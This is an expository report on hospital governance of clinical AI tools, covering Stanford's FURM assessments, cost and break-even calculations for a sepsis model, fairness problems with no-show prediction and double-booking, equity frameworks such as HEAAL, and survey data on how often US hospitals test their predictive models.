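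Share of benefit achieved = (value with the model − value if nobody is treated) ÷ (value with unlimited staff − value if nobody is treated)

The team compared showing doctors an alert during a visit, which they sometimes ignored, with having nurses review the model's predictions each day and refer patients directly to a specialist. If the specialist could see two patients a day, the benefit stopped growing once the nurses could handle about three a day. Hiring nurses beyond that point would have wasted money, and a more accurate model would have helped less than a second specialist. The comparison somewhat favours the nurse-led approach, because the team assumed that nurses never ignored a prediction.

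The financial projection covers the year of deployment and the next five years. Analysts compare the hospital's finances with and without the tool, counting the cost of buying or building it, maintaining it, staffing the new workflow and treating the patients it finds. They then raise each assumption by 10% to see which ones matter most. For the arterial disease model, profit depended most on how many patients stayed with Stanford, how many the model flagged and what share of those flags were correct. Staff salaries and inflation mattered least. Stanford removed the dollar figures from the published example, so outsiders cannot check the result.

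An error in the model's measured performance would therefore cause an error in the budget. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, a paper on language models in public health, criticises FURM for lacking a specific test of model performance. Stanford does recommend measures and a testing plan for each tool but has no standard pass mark.

By early 2024, the team had completed the first stage for six tools.

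| Tool | Patients a year | Financial projection | Went ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Helping cancer patients avoid emergency visits | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |
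| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

The cancer project would have needed full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group of patients. The team thought the project might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer. The heart attack tool would have helped too few patients to justify its cost. For the sepsis model, the projected cost of missed cases, such as longer hospital stays, was too high relative to the gains from the cases it caught.

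Stanford does not require every tool to pay for itself. It uses the projection to identify any extra cost early, so that leaders can budget for it or find outside support. This is the right use of the projection, because a hospital can sustain a tool that loses money if it knows how large the loss will be.

Others have begun to borrow from the method. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a statement of expert opinion, draws on FURM and recommends simulation so that departments can drop a weak product before spending more time on it. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study plan for a model to detect a connective tissue disorder, includes an APLUS simulation for a similar reason. A hospital would find the financial part harder to copy, because only the simulation is available as software and the projections depend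 on help from Stanford's finance department.

### A three-year budget for a sepsis model

A hospital without Stanford's analysts can still do a simpler calculation. Suppose a sepsis model costs $150,000 a year to license, $100,000 to integrate with the hospital's records and $80,000 a year to validate and monitor. Over three years that comes to:

3 × $150,000 + $100,000 + 3 × $80,000 = $790,000

This is about $263,000 a year. If earlier treatment shortens intensive care stays and each day avoided saves the hospital $4,000, the model pays for itself when it avoids about 66 days a year.

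The invented hospital in the section on testing had 600 sepsis cases a year, and the model gave useful early warning for 160 of them. For the model to pay for itself, those warnings would have to save an average of 0.4 days each, or about ten hours, in intensive care. The hospital could check this in a pilot. If clinicians think earlier antibiotics might save only two hours on average, the model would not cover its cost.

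The $4,000 may overstate what the hospital saves when a patient spends one less day in intensive care. It is an average cost that includes the building, equipment and staff on fixed salaries, which the hospital pays for even when a bed is empty. If an avoided day saves only $1,000 in drugs, supplies and overtime, the hospital needs about 263 avoided days a year to break even. But if intensive care is always full, an empty bed lets the hospital admit another patient and earn more.

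The largest uncertainty may be who keeps the savings. A hospital paid a fixed sum for each stay keeps the $4,000 when the stay gets shorter. If the insurer pays by the day, the insurer saves money instead, because it pays for fewer days.

| How the insurer pays | Hospital's gain from each day avoided | Days needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum per stay | $4,000 | 66 |
| A fixed sum per stay, with half the savings returned to the insurer | $2,000 | 132 |
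| $4,000 a day | Nothing | No number is enough |
| $5,000 a day | A loss of $1,000 | No number is enough |

In the last case, a model that avoids 66 days costs the hospital about $329,000 a year: $263,000 for the model and $66,000 in lost profit. The insurer saves $330,000. Overall, the care costs no more than before and patients leave intensive care sooner, but the hospital has a strong financial reason to cancel the model. The hospital could ask the insurer to share the cost. If it has several insurers, it would have to do this calculation for each one.

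Direct payment for using the model is unlikely to fill the gap. Kim and colleagues noted in 2023 that insurers were only starting to pay for algorithms, and almost entirely for those that the FDA regulates as devices. A vendor that keeps its product outside FDA review avoids the cost of that review, but its customers may be unable to claim a separate payment for using the product.

### What deployment and oversight cost

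The licence is often the easiest cost to find. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative tools in hospital administration, recommends also counting integration, training, the time people spend checking output, incident response, maintenance, governance and opportunity costs (what staff could have done instead). The sepsis budget leaves out some of these costs, including the time nurses spend on the model's 1,770 alerts a year. If each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes and an hour of nursing costs $60, that adds about $27,000 a year, and the hospital must avoid 73 days instead of 66 to break even.

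The same problem affects tools that seem almost free. When Stanford assessed a tool that used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team skipped the simulation and the financial projection and did only the ethical review, so that a pilot could start. That was reasonable for a pilot, but before wider use a hospital would need to know whether doctors spend less time reading and correcting a draft than writing a reply.

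*FLARE* (2026) offers a more systematic way to count costs. It uses time-driven activity-based costing, in which analysts divide care into steps, estimate how long each takes and multiply that time by the cost per minute of the people and equipment involved. They do this with and without the AI tool, then add the cost of developing and running the tool. Because many of the inputs are guesses, the method uses fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with imprecise values. The paper applies it to a tool for finding blocked brain arteries on stroke patients' scans. This early assessment cannot replace a record of what hospitals actually spend.

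Few typical costs are available for comparison. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one model into a workflow, but the estimate comes from a 2017 source. A hospital planning a budget should get current quotes from vendors and estimate its own staff time.

Oversight accounts for $240,000 of the $790,000 in the example, or about 30%. Much of that could go on chart review. At ten minutes per alert, a clinician would need 295 hours to review a year's alerts. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $44,000, more than half the yearly allowance for validation and monitoring. If the hospital cancelled all validation and monitoring, it would need to avoid only 46 days a year to break even. A manager who has to show a return therefore has a reason to cut the work that would reveal whether the model was failing. The hospital can reduce this temptation by approving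 the licence and the cost of oversight together and refusing to fund one without the other.

Oversight costs also grow with the number of tools. If Duke had spent $80,000 a year on each of the 52 models it managed in 2022, the total would have been about $4.2 million. The actual total was probably much lower, since a simple points score needs less attention than a sepsis model. Duke-Margolis (2024) advises health systems to match their governance to their resources. Staff time was the limit at Stanford, where the team could complete one stage of one assessment a month, so it could take at most four tools a year through all three stages.

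Smaller hospitals pay more per patient for the same checks. Suppose a hospital a fifth of the size pays a fifth of the licence fee, $30,000 a year, but the same amounts for integration, validation and monitoring. It would spend $430,000 over three years and would have to avoid 36 days of intensive care a year to break even. With only 32 useful early warnings a year, each would have to save more than a day of intensive care, compared with ten hours at the larger hospital. Shared testing could lower the cost, which is the financial argument for CHAI's assurance labs and HAIP's regional networks.

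A forecast is also useful only if someone later compares it with the accounts. The Digital Medicine Society's guidance on health technology includes return on investment and total cost of ownership in its monitoring phase. Duke could do the same by adding one question on spending to its Sustained Impact form.

### Do payback tests favour billing software?

If a hospital judges tools by its own accounts, a dollar of extra billing counts the same as a dollar saved by preventing an infection. Software that finds missing billing codes earns money from the first month, while a sepsis model may earn nothing even when it works, because the insurer keeps the savings or the main benefit is that people survive. A hospital that ranked tools by payback would therefore tend to buy the billing software first.

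Stanford's results fit this objection but are weak evidence for it. Both tools that went ahead could pay for themselves, and one was for documentation and coding. Callahan and colleagues warned that this tool could raise patients' own costs. The three tools that needed outside support all had clinical aims, and none went ahead. However, if Stanford had chosen two of the six tools at random, there would have been a one-in-five chance that both could pay for themselves. The other tool that went ahead, the arterial disease model, is also clinical, and the calcium tool had not advanced despite its good financial projection.

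A clinical tool can raise the same problem. A significant part of the arterial disease model's projected profit came from testing patients it had wrongly flagged. Flagging 10% more patients would increase profit, so the hospital would have a financial reason to lower the alert threshold and test more healthy people. The assessors noted that insurers might object. The incentive would exist even without a projection, but the clinicians who set the threshold might not know about it.

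Safety tools could still be lost if the review left out money. A department might launch a sepsis model on a one-year grant, let the old routine checks lapse and then lose the model when the grant ended. Patients could then be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the model.

It is better to decide whether a tool is worth its cost before asking whether it will earn the money back. NICE's standards include cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares a technology's cost with the health it produces, so a tool can pass without saving any money. If the sepsis model prevented ten deaths in three years and saved nothing, it would cost $79,000 for each death prevented. Many hospitals would consider that worth paying. They would then need a source of $263,000 a year for as long as the model is in use.

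## Ethical review before deployment

A hospital can use an accurate tool that it can easily afford and still treat some patients unfairly. Callahan and colleagues say that the frameworks from HAIP, CHAI and Duke lack an ethical review that would reveal this before deployment, just as they say the frameworks neglect financial sustainability. Such a review has to answer three questions:

1. Does the tool perform equally well for different groups?
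2. Does the hospital's use of the tool share benefits and burdens fairly?
3. Should the hospital use a tool for this purpose at all?

A bias check, in which the hospital compares a tool's accuracy between groups, answers only the first.

### Accurate predictions and unfair waits

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some use a model to predict who will not come and then book a second patient into the same slot. If both come, one has to wait.

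Suppose a clinic books 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have poor transport. The model rates each patient as high-risk or low-risk, and the clinic double-books every high-risk patient.

| | Patients with poor transport | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Booked | 200 | 800 |
| Rated high-risk, so double-booked | 120 | 80 |
| Share of high-risk patients who miss the visit | 40% | 40% |
| Share of low-risk patients who miss the visit | 10% | 10% |
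| Patients who come | 144 | 696 |
| Patients who come and find their slot double-booked | 72 (50%) | 48 (7%) |

A high-risk rating means the same thing for patients with poor transport as for other patients, so the model passes a common test for bias. But among patients who reach the clinic, half of those with poor transport have to share their slot, compared with 7% of the others.

A different bias test would detect part of this. The model's specificity (here, the share it rated low-risk among patients who keep their appointments) is 50% for patients with poor transport and 93% for the rest. When groups miss visits at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't pass both tests, so the clinic has to decide which one matters, which depends on how it uses the predictions. If it offered the 200 high-risk patients a free ride, the results of both tests would stay the same, but patients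 with poor transport would get 60% of the rides instead of 60% of the double-booked slots.

Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had raised this problem about models built into health record software. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested one such model on 92,457 patients, who missed 23% of their appointments. The model's AUC was 0.58, little better than guessing. A bias check might have missed this weakness because the model was similarly weak for most racial and ethnic groups.

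In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain how accurate predictions of missed appointments lead to unequal waits. The most efficient schedule gives double-booked slots, and the slots right after them, to the patients least likely to come. Waits are longest in these slots. Black patients in the United States have historically missed more appointments, partly because more of them have low incomes, so they get most of these slots. The paper compares four remedies, measuring efficiency by patients' waiting time and doctors' idle time and overtime.

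| Remedy | Difference in waiting time between Black and other patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every patient is equally likely to come | None | 14% |
| Leave social and economic data out of the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the patients expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

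The last remedy changes only how the clinic uses the predictions, and it gives the best combination of fairness and efficiency. However, Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that using patients' race raises legal questions. The remedy also equalises waits only between racial groups, so wheelchair users of every race might still wait longest.

The third question would remain even if waits were equal, because the clinic would still be treating a missed bus as a scheduling problem, when it is also a reason a patient goes without care. Someone has to compare double-booking with rides, phone visits or evening appointments, and accuracy figures can't settle that choice. Double-booking may still be defensible, because an empty slot doesn't help people on the waiting list either.

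A bias check can also count against a tool that would reduce inequity. Suppose a model for kidney disease flags 100 patients from a group that doctors seldom test. Sixty have the disease, but only 40 have a diagnosis in their records. The check would count only 40% of the flags as correct instead of 60%, and the hospital might reject a model that could have found 20 undiagnosed people. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, call this "inequitable underdiagnosis". They say a hospital must offer tests to all high-risk patients to find out how the model affects equity.

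### Most research is about the model

Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in clinical algorithms, 28 of which dealt with race or ethnicity. They report that 85% of the studies found an effective reduction, 8% found the method ineffective and 5% found no effect. The results show that developers can often narrow a gap in a model's predictions, though researchers may be more likely to publish successes. All 35 studies used past data and none tested its method in a real clinical setting, so the review does not show that any patient received fairer care. The search ended in November 2022, so the review covers little about generative tools.

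*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, sorts 66 documents from January 2022 to January 2026 by topic, counting some more than once. Twenty-three cover fairness measures, 20 continuous monitoring, 17 audits, 17 governance and eight representative data. The five topics do not include whether a hospital should pursue a given use at all, although that may come up under governance. The review relies heavily on European official sources, so it is an imperfect guide to American practice.

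For *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024), researchers interviewed 17 people at 13 institutions and left equity until the end to see who would raise it unprompted. Only four institutions treated bias or equity as a priority, usually because of one person's interest. Most interviewees who discussed the subject focused on the model's data or its accuracy across groups. One interviewee's team, however, had considered who tends to miss appointments when assessing a model that predicts them. The group included people who need a wheelchair or lack transport, who would be "the worst people to get double-booked" if they did come.

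*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should judge a model together with the practices around it, much as doctors judge a drug together with its dose and the patients who receive it. By this standard, double-booking appointments and offering patients free rides are different interventions that use the same model, and each needs its own evidence.

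### Who would have to object?

In HAIP's framework, the best time to object to double-booking is the first decision point, when the clinic defines the problem. Patients with poor transport could explain then that they miss appointments because of the bus, but involving them this early is only an aspiration. The tests on underserved groups at the fifth point would address only the first question. Kim and colleagues' interviewees also named disparities in care as a major risk and wanted governance bodies to work with community members. Someone could therefore object at several points, but nobody would be required to, and the interviewees' usual reasons for abandoning a tool did not include unfair use.

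Double-booking might fail the blueprint's test that outcomes should be no worse than the status quo, because patients with poor transport would wait longer. CHAI wants each health system to put someone in charge of checking for unequal effects. That person would have a duty to object, but CHAI does not say that they could stop the tool.

Duke's committee does have that power. On its Real-World Readiness form, Duke Health treats fairness results as part of an analysis of risks and benefits and asks for fairness and equity measures in the monitoring plan. A reviewer could use these requests to ask who will wait longer. However, the form has no separate question about the tool's purpose or who bears its burdens. A team could submit accuracy figures by race and reasonably believe that was enough. The clinic might not register the model at all if it regarded scheduling as administration rather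 than patient care.

Callahan and colleagues are right that none of the three frameworks requires a separate review of conflicting values, but wrong if they mean that the frameworks ignore ethics. HAIP and CHAI raise many of the right concerns but don't give anyone the power to refuse a use. Duke's committee has that power, though it may never discuss conflicts between values.

### Why research-ethics boards see few of these projects

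Duke's committee can also send a team to the institutional review board (IRB) for approval first. Hospitals can't rely on IRBs to review most AI tools, because IRBs review research, which federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A clinic that double-books patients to fill its own slots is trying to improve its service, which hospitals call quality improvement rather than research.

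Whether a new schedule needs ethical review can therefore depend on why the clinic introduces it. If researchers randomly assigned 20 clinics to double-booking or ordinary scheduling and planned to publish the results, they would normally need to submit the project to an IRB. If a manager introduced double-booking at all 20, the project would probably count as operations, although it would affect more patients and nobody would be measuring the harm.

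The distinction is sensible, since a hospital could hardly function if it needed an IRB's permission to change a rota. HAIP's interview study and its work on HEAAL were both exempt as quality improvement, which seems reasonable for conversations with professionals. But the distinction depends on a project's aim, not on how much harm it could do. IRB review is also a poor substitute for an ethical review of deployment, because an IRB's main job is to protect the participants in a study. It may approve a careful three-month trial of double-booking without deciding whether the clinic should continue the practice for ten years.

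### HEAAL, step by step

*Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* reports that HEAAL, HAIP's method for assessing health equity, grew out of a February 2023 workshop with 77 participants. HEAAL has 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for a new one, arranged under the eight decision points. The procedures specify which staff or patients should take part and which data are needed. The table applies them to the missed-appointment model, using invented findings.

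| Decision points | What the hospital does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Reads the research, consults staff and patients, and looks for inequities in its own records | Patients with poor transport miss more visits |
| 3 | Sets an equity objective and chooses fairness measures, with reasons | No group should wait longer than it does now |
| 4 | Designs the workflow with its users and with disadvantaged patients | Patients ask for rides or phone visits |
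| 5 | Tests the model on past and live data for each group | The predictions are equally accurate |
| 6 | Explains the tool and its risks to staff and patients, and collects feedback | Patients report long waits |
| 7 and 8 | Tracks inequities, then updates or retires the tool if it misses the objective | The clinic stops double-booking |

HEAAL addresses the second question directly, because its designers separate an algorithm's fairness from its effect on health equity. It also touches on the third, since the hospital must judge whether the tool suits the problem and whether a simpler method would work.

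HEAAL's weakest point is the objective, which the hospital sets for itself. Kim and colleagues allow anything from greatly reducing inequity to keeping it at its current level. They also worry that a hospital could use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp" by choosing a convenient group of patients or reporting only favourable results. They suggest an independent public registry where hospitals would record their plans and progress, as researchers do for clinical trials. This would make it harder to change the objective later, but someone would have to run the registry and read the entries.

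Duke data scientists who tried an early version asked for instructions such as "seek approval from" a named person instead of "engage" that person. A hospital can engage a patient representative and then ignore the advice, but if it needs the representative's approval, it has to change or drop a plan the representative rejects.

HEAAL also takes a lot of work. Its designers concede that hospitals can't apply all of it to every tool without significant support, and that each hospital must repeat the assessment because its patients, staff and workflow differ. As of 2024, they had tested it only on a pediatric sepsis model built by Duke. It still needed testing on generative tools and on purchased tools, which make up most of the AI in health care.

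### Stanford's interviews

The ethical part of Stanford's FURM assessment is a search for what Callahan and colleagues call value collisions, where groups of people disagree about how a model should work or what it should do. It has four steps:

1. Ethicists interview the model's developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff.
2. They ask about seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patients' autonomy.
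3. They propose changes to the model or workflow, or ask the developers to do so.
4. Their findings go into a report for a committee of senior leaders, who recommend whether the project should advance.

In the missed-appointment case, the manager might want full slots, the doctor to finish on time, and the patient to be seen without losing half a day's pay. The interviews would reveal this conflict before anyone paid for the software. The ethicists could then suggest rides for high-risk patients and double-booking only for people who agree to it.

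Stanford's assessors raised some questions that a bias check would not have. For the model that screens emergency patients for a severe heart attack, they asked whether other patients would find it harder to get a heart tracing. For the tool that measures calcium in heart arteries, they asked who would be responsible for acting on the scores.

Stanford's only published full report, on the arterial disease model, falls well short of the method. The ethicists interviewed only the people leading the design. They noted that they had not captured other stakeholders' views or assessed any value collision apart from the risk of unintended uses. They found that most of the patients would probably be white, although one aim was to find missed cases among patients who were not white men. Stanford still recommended going ahead with planning.

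The ethicists do not appear to have a veto either. When Callahan and colleagues explain why a tool did not advance, they cite cost or the small number of patients. They do say that leaders favoured projects whose ethical problems the hospital could monitor or fix. A problem it could neither monitor nor fix should therefore count against a tool, but none of the six cases clearly tests this.

### Telling patients and asking them

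One of Stanford's interview questions is what, if anything, patients should be told. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises an article on this question by Michelle Mello, a law professor who also worked on FURM, and her colleagues. Under the doctrine of informed consent, a doctor must disclose information that would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a service. In recent surveys, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly.

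These figures suggest that AI matters to many patients. But in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), another law professor, Sara Gerke, says there are few court cases and current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure of AI in most situations. Doctors do not usually mention older decision aids, such as software that reads heart tracings. Mello and colleagues also oppose disclosing every tool because this could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

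The choice between telling patients about a tool and asking their permission depends on whether they have a real alternative. A doctor can easily ask before turning on an AI scribe and write the note herself if the patient refuses. Asking every inpatient about a sepsis model would achieve less, since refusing would only mean that nurses got no alert. A general notice that the hospital uses such models is probably enough.

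The case for telling patients about the missed-appointment model is stronger. A patient who knows that the clinic has double-booked the 9 a.m. slot can ask for another time or arrange more time off work. But a sentence on the registration form would not make the practice fair. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* criticises this kind of "front-door consent" because patients rarely read or understand the forms and must accept them to get care at the clinic. Patients with poor transport are also likely to have the fewest other clinics to choose from.

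### Would a separate review add only delay?

Some clinicians would say that they already weigh benefit and harm for each patient, so an ethics review repeats their work and delays useful tools. Delay can be harmful. The invented sepsis model in the earlier sections gave 160 useful early warnings a year, so a month's delay would lose about 13 of them.

The delay could be shorter, however. At Stanford, the ethical interviews can run alongside the simulation and the financial projection. A hospital could also hold interviews only for tools that raise a conflict. The committee would still ask the second and third questions about every tool, which might take ten minutes for a sepsis model whose purpose nobody disputes.

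The claim about duplication is weaker. A doctor judges what is best for the patient in the room, but a scheduling model affects patients before they arrive, and a doctor may never learn why one of them waited an hour. Doctors also benefit from a full schedule, so they are not neutral judges of double-booking.

Another option is to improve the culture instead of adding a review. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* presents the Mayo Clinic's support for specialised advisory groups, education in AI ethics and research on patients' concerns as ways to build a culture, not as traditional governance. Staff who have learned to ask who will bear the burden are more likely to object to double-booking, but their objection may have no effect unless it reaches someone who can refuse.

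An existing committee that can stop a tool could do much of the ethical review instead of a new body. Duke, for example, could add a question to its Impact Potential form asking who will be worse off if the tool works exactly as intended.

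## Evidence that the frameworks are used and that they help

Better forms and checklists help patients only if hospitals complete them carefully and act on the answers. National surveys show that most hospitals with prediction models now test at least some of them on local data, although this is much less common at independent hospitals. There is very little evidence on whether this work makes patients healthier.

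### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospitals' information technology. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 round. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% evaluated the models for accuracy but only 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

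Local testing was more common a year later. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023 by the same measure. Among hospitals that used them, the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that tested all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after launch.

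The increase came mainly from hospitals that already tested some models and began to test more of them. The share that tested at least a few for accuracy hardly changed, from 80% to 82%. Most of the others, 15% of users, did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% of users did not know about bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person has not heard of a test, its results have probably had little influence on how the hospital uses the model.

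Many hospitals do some of the checks but not others. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 47% of users did all three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) on most or all of their models. Another 33% did none of them on most of their models.

The table shows Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024. The last three columns give the share of users that carried out each check on all or most of their models.

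| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |

Belonging to a system makes more difference to accuracy testing than a hospital's size does. The gap is 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, but only nine between large and small ones. A small hospital in a large system can rely on the system's data scientists, while an independent hospital has to find its own. The national improvement also came from system members, whose rate of accuracy testing rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024. The rate at independent hospitals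 was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

Independent hospitals use fewer models, however, so similar shares of the two groups use predictive models without reporting that they test most of them for accuracy (22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members).

Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' possible reasons for not testing: cost, lack of technical skill, no financial reward, underestimating the harm and a belief that testing isn't required.

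### What a "yes" in the survey means

The figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do on their own patients. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asks whether hospitals have evaluated models with data from "your hospital or health system", the same wording as in 2024. A rural hospital could answer yes because its parent system had tested a sepsis model at a city hospital 200 miles away, which is not what HAIP, CHAI and Duke mean by local validation. A single test on last year's records would also count, even if the model did badly and the hospital kept it.

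Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found almost the same rates of testing. They used the same surveys, so their result confirms the calculations but adds no independent evidence. Only about half of hospitals answered in 2024. The study also found that hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and outside a system. The researchers gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that rarely respond, but this cannot correct the figures if the small hospitals that did reply were unusually well organised.

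More worryingly, Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to nearly 17% in 2024. These hospitals are unlikely to have asked how the developers trained the models.

Committees like Duke's seem to be common. In 2024, 66% of the hospitals that used predictive models had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating them. Three-quarters named more than one responsible party, and a quarter named exactly four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where several teams check the same financial model. But HAIP's interviewees complained that nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring, and a hospital with four responsible parties could easily have the same problem.

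The survey form has no question about which framework a hospital follows, so the increase in testing cannot be credited to HAIP, CHAI or Duke. Hospitals may have tested more because of federal rules, lawyers' advice or news reports about Epic's first sepsis model.

Less is known about checks on generative tools, which are now more common than predictive ones. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 round used generative AI and 69% used predictive models. AI scribes were used by 73%. The share of hospitals with a generative tool built into their health records rose from 32% to 61% in a year. The 2025 form includes separate questions on whether hospitals monitor generative tools and test them for accuracy and bias, but the paper covers adoption and does not report those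 answers.

There is some reason for concern, because 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models in 2024 already had generative AI in their health records. Generative tools are also reaching small hospitals more evenly than predictive models. Critical access hospitals, a federal category for small hospitals far from any other, were eight percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive models in 2025, but there was no statistically significant difference for generative tools.

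### Which hospitals can do the work

To follow any of the three frameworks in full, a hospital needs a clinician to lead each project, a data scientist or statistician to test the model on different groups of patients, and an informatics specialist to connect a silent trial to live records. It also needs people to review charts, negotiate with vendors and monitor the tool for years. They all depend on past records that a computer can analyse. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of medical AI research, recommends that health systems check whether they have these skills before they adopt a tool.

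*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* divides these requirements into five levels.

| Level | Intended for | Staff and infrastructure | How the organisation tests tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations starting to explore AI | Basic IT and compliance; support from vendors | Confirms that the vendor's product works |
| 2 | The minimum for any organisation that uses AI | IT department, clinical informatics, quality improvement and contract staff | Structured tests with basic validation |
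| 3 | Community and regional health systems | Data scientists, a central data store and staff dedicated to AI | Full validation, including checks for bias |
| 4 | Major academic medical centres | AI researchers, an ethics committee and advanced computing | Also runs prospective studies |
| 5 | The leading academic centres | A governance institute and top research teams | Studies across several centres |

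An organisation's weakest area determines its level. A hospital with an excellent committee and thorough tests is still at level 2 if it does not monitor its tools. HAIP, CHAI and Duke all call for local tests on subgroups followed by monitoring, so their advice is written for hospitals at level 3 or above. The levels come from a reading of published guidance, and nobody has shown that patients are safer at level 3 than at level 2. A hospital can still use the levels to plan which post to fill next.

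North Country Healthcare's trouble with its internet and staffing suggests that some providers would struggle to reach level 1. That group of clinics had free expert help from HAIP, so clinics without such help would probably find it harder. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may suit patients very different from their own.

The main account of how health systems organise this work, by Parker and colleagues, is less informative about small providers. They drew on a working group from six systems, including Mayo, Stanford and Kaiser Permanente, and on interviews with others. They found that systems with less AI expertise tended to assign assessments to one central team. Some added AI to their existing software reviews and trained the reviewers to ask the right questions, which is probably the most realistic option for a small hospital because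 it needs no new committee.

Parker and colleagues also report that very small teams sometimes judged a tool's local performance through a qualitative pilot, in which staff try the tool and give feedback. Such a pilot can show that an alert appears on the wrong screen or interrupts the medication round. But it is poor at finding patients a sepsis model misses, because nurses see only the alerts that fire.

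Some hospitals also have too few patients to test a model alone, however good their staff. Suppose a rural hospital has 20 sepsis cases a year and its model catches 12 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. By the formula used earlier for subgroups, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.21

The true sensitivity could be from about 39% to 81%, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model meets a vendor's promise of 80%. It would need about nine years of cases to reduce the margin of error to seven percentage points. Such a hospital has to rely partly on results from similar hospitals or from the assurance labs that CHAI proposed.

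### How two reviews rated the frameworks

Two systematic reviews published in 2026 compared guidance of this kind. Alami and colleagues assessed 19 governance frameworks from around the world. They gave each a score from 1 to 7 for its description of the problem, the range of people involved, the methods used to write it, its recommendations and how easily an organisation could put it into practice. They then converted the total to a percentage:

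Overall score = (total − 5) ÷ 30

HAIP's 2023 interview study received 4, 4, 3, 4 and 1, a total of 16, so its overall score was 37%.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance* counted how many of seven topics, from organisational structure to monitoring, each framework covered. Its abstract gives a total of 35 frameworks, but the results and table include only 29.

| Framework | Alami and colleagues' score | Topics covered in the other review |
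|---|---|---|
| Duke's 2022 paper on ABCDS Oversight | 47%, moderate | 7 of 7 |
| Duke's 2024 paper on evaluation criteria | 43%, moderate | Not included |
| HAIP's 2023 interview study | 37%, low | Not included |
| HAIP's 2024 method for assessing equity (HEAAL) | Not included | 6 of 7 |
| CHAI's later guidance | Not included | 6 of 7 |
| Stanford's FURM assessment | Not included | 6 of 7 |

Duke did better in the review that counted topics because a framework could get full marks there by covering monitoring, even if it didn't explain how to fund it. Neither review assessed CHAI's 2023 blueprint, so its influence on hospitals' policies is better evidence about it than these scores are.

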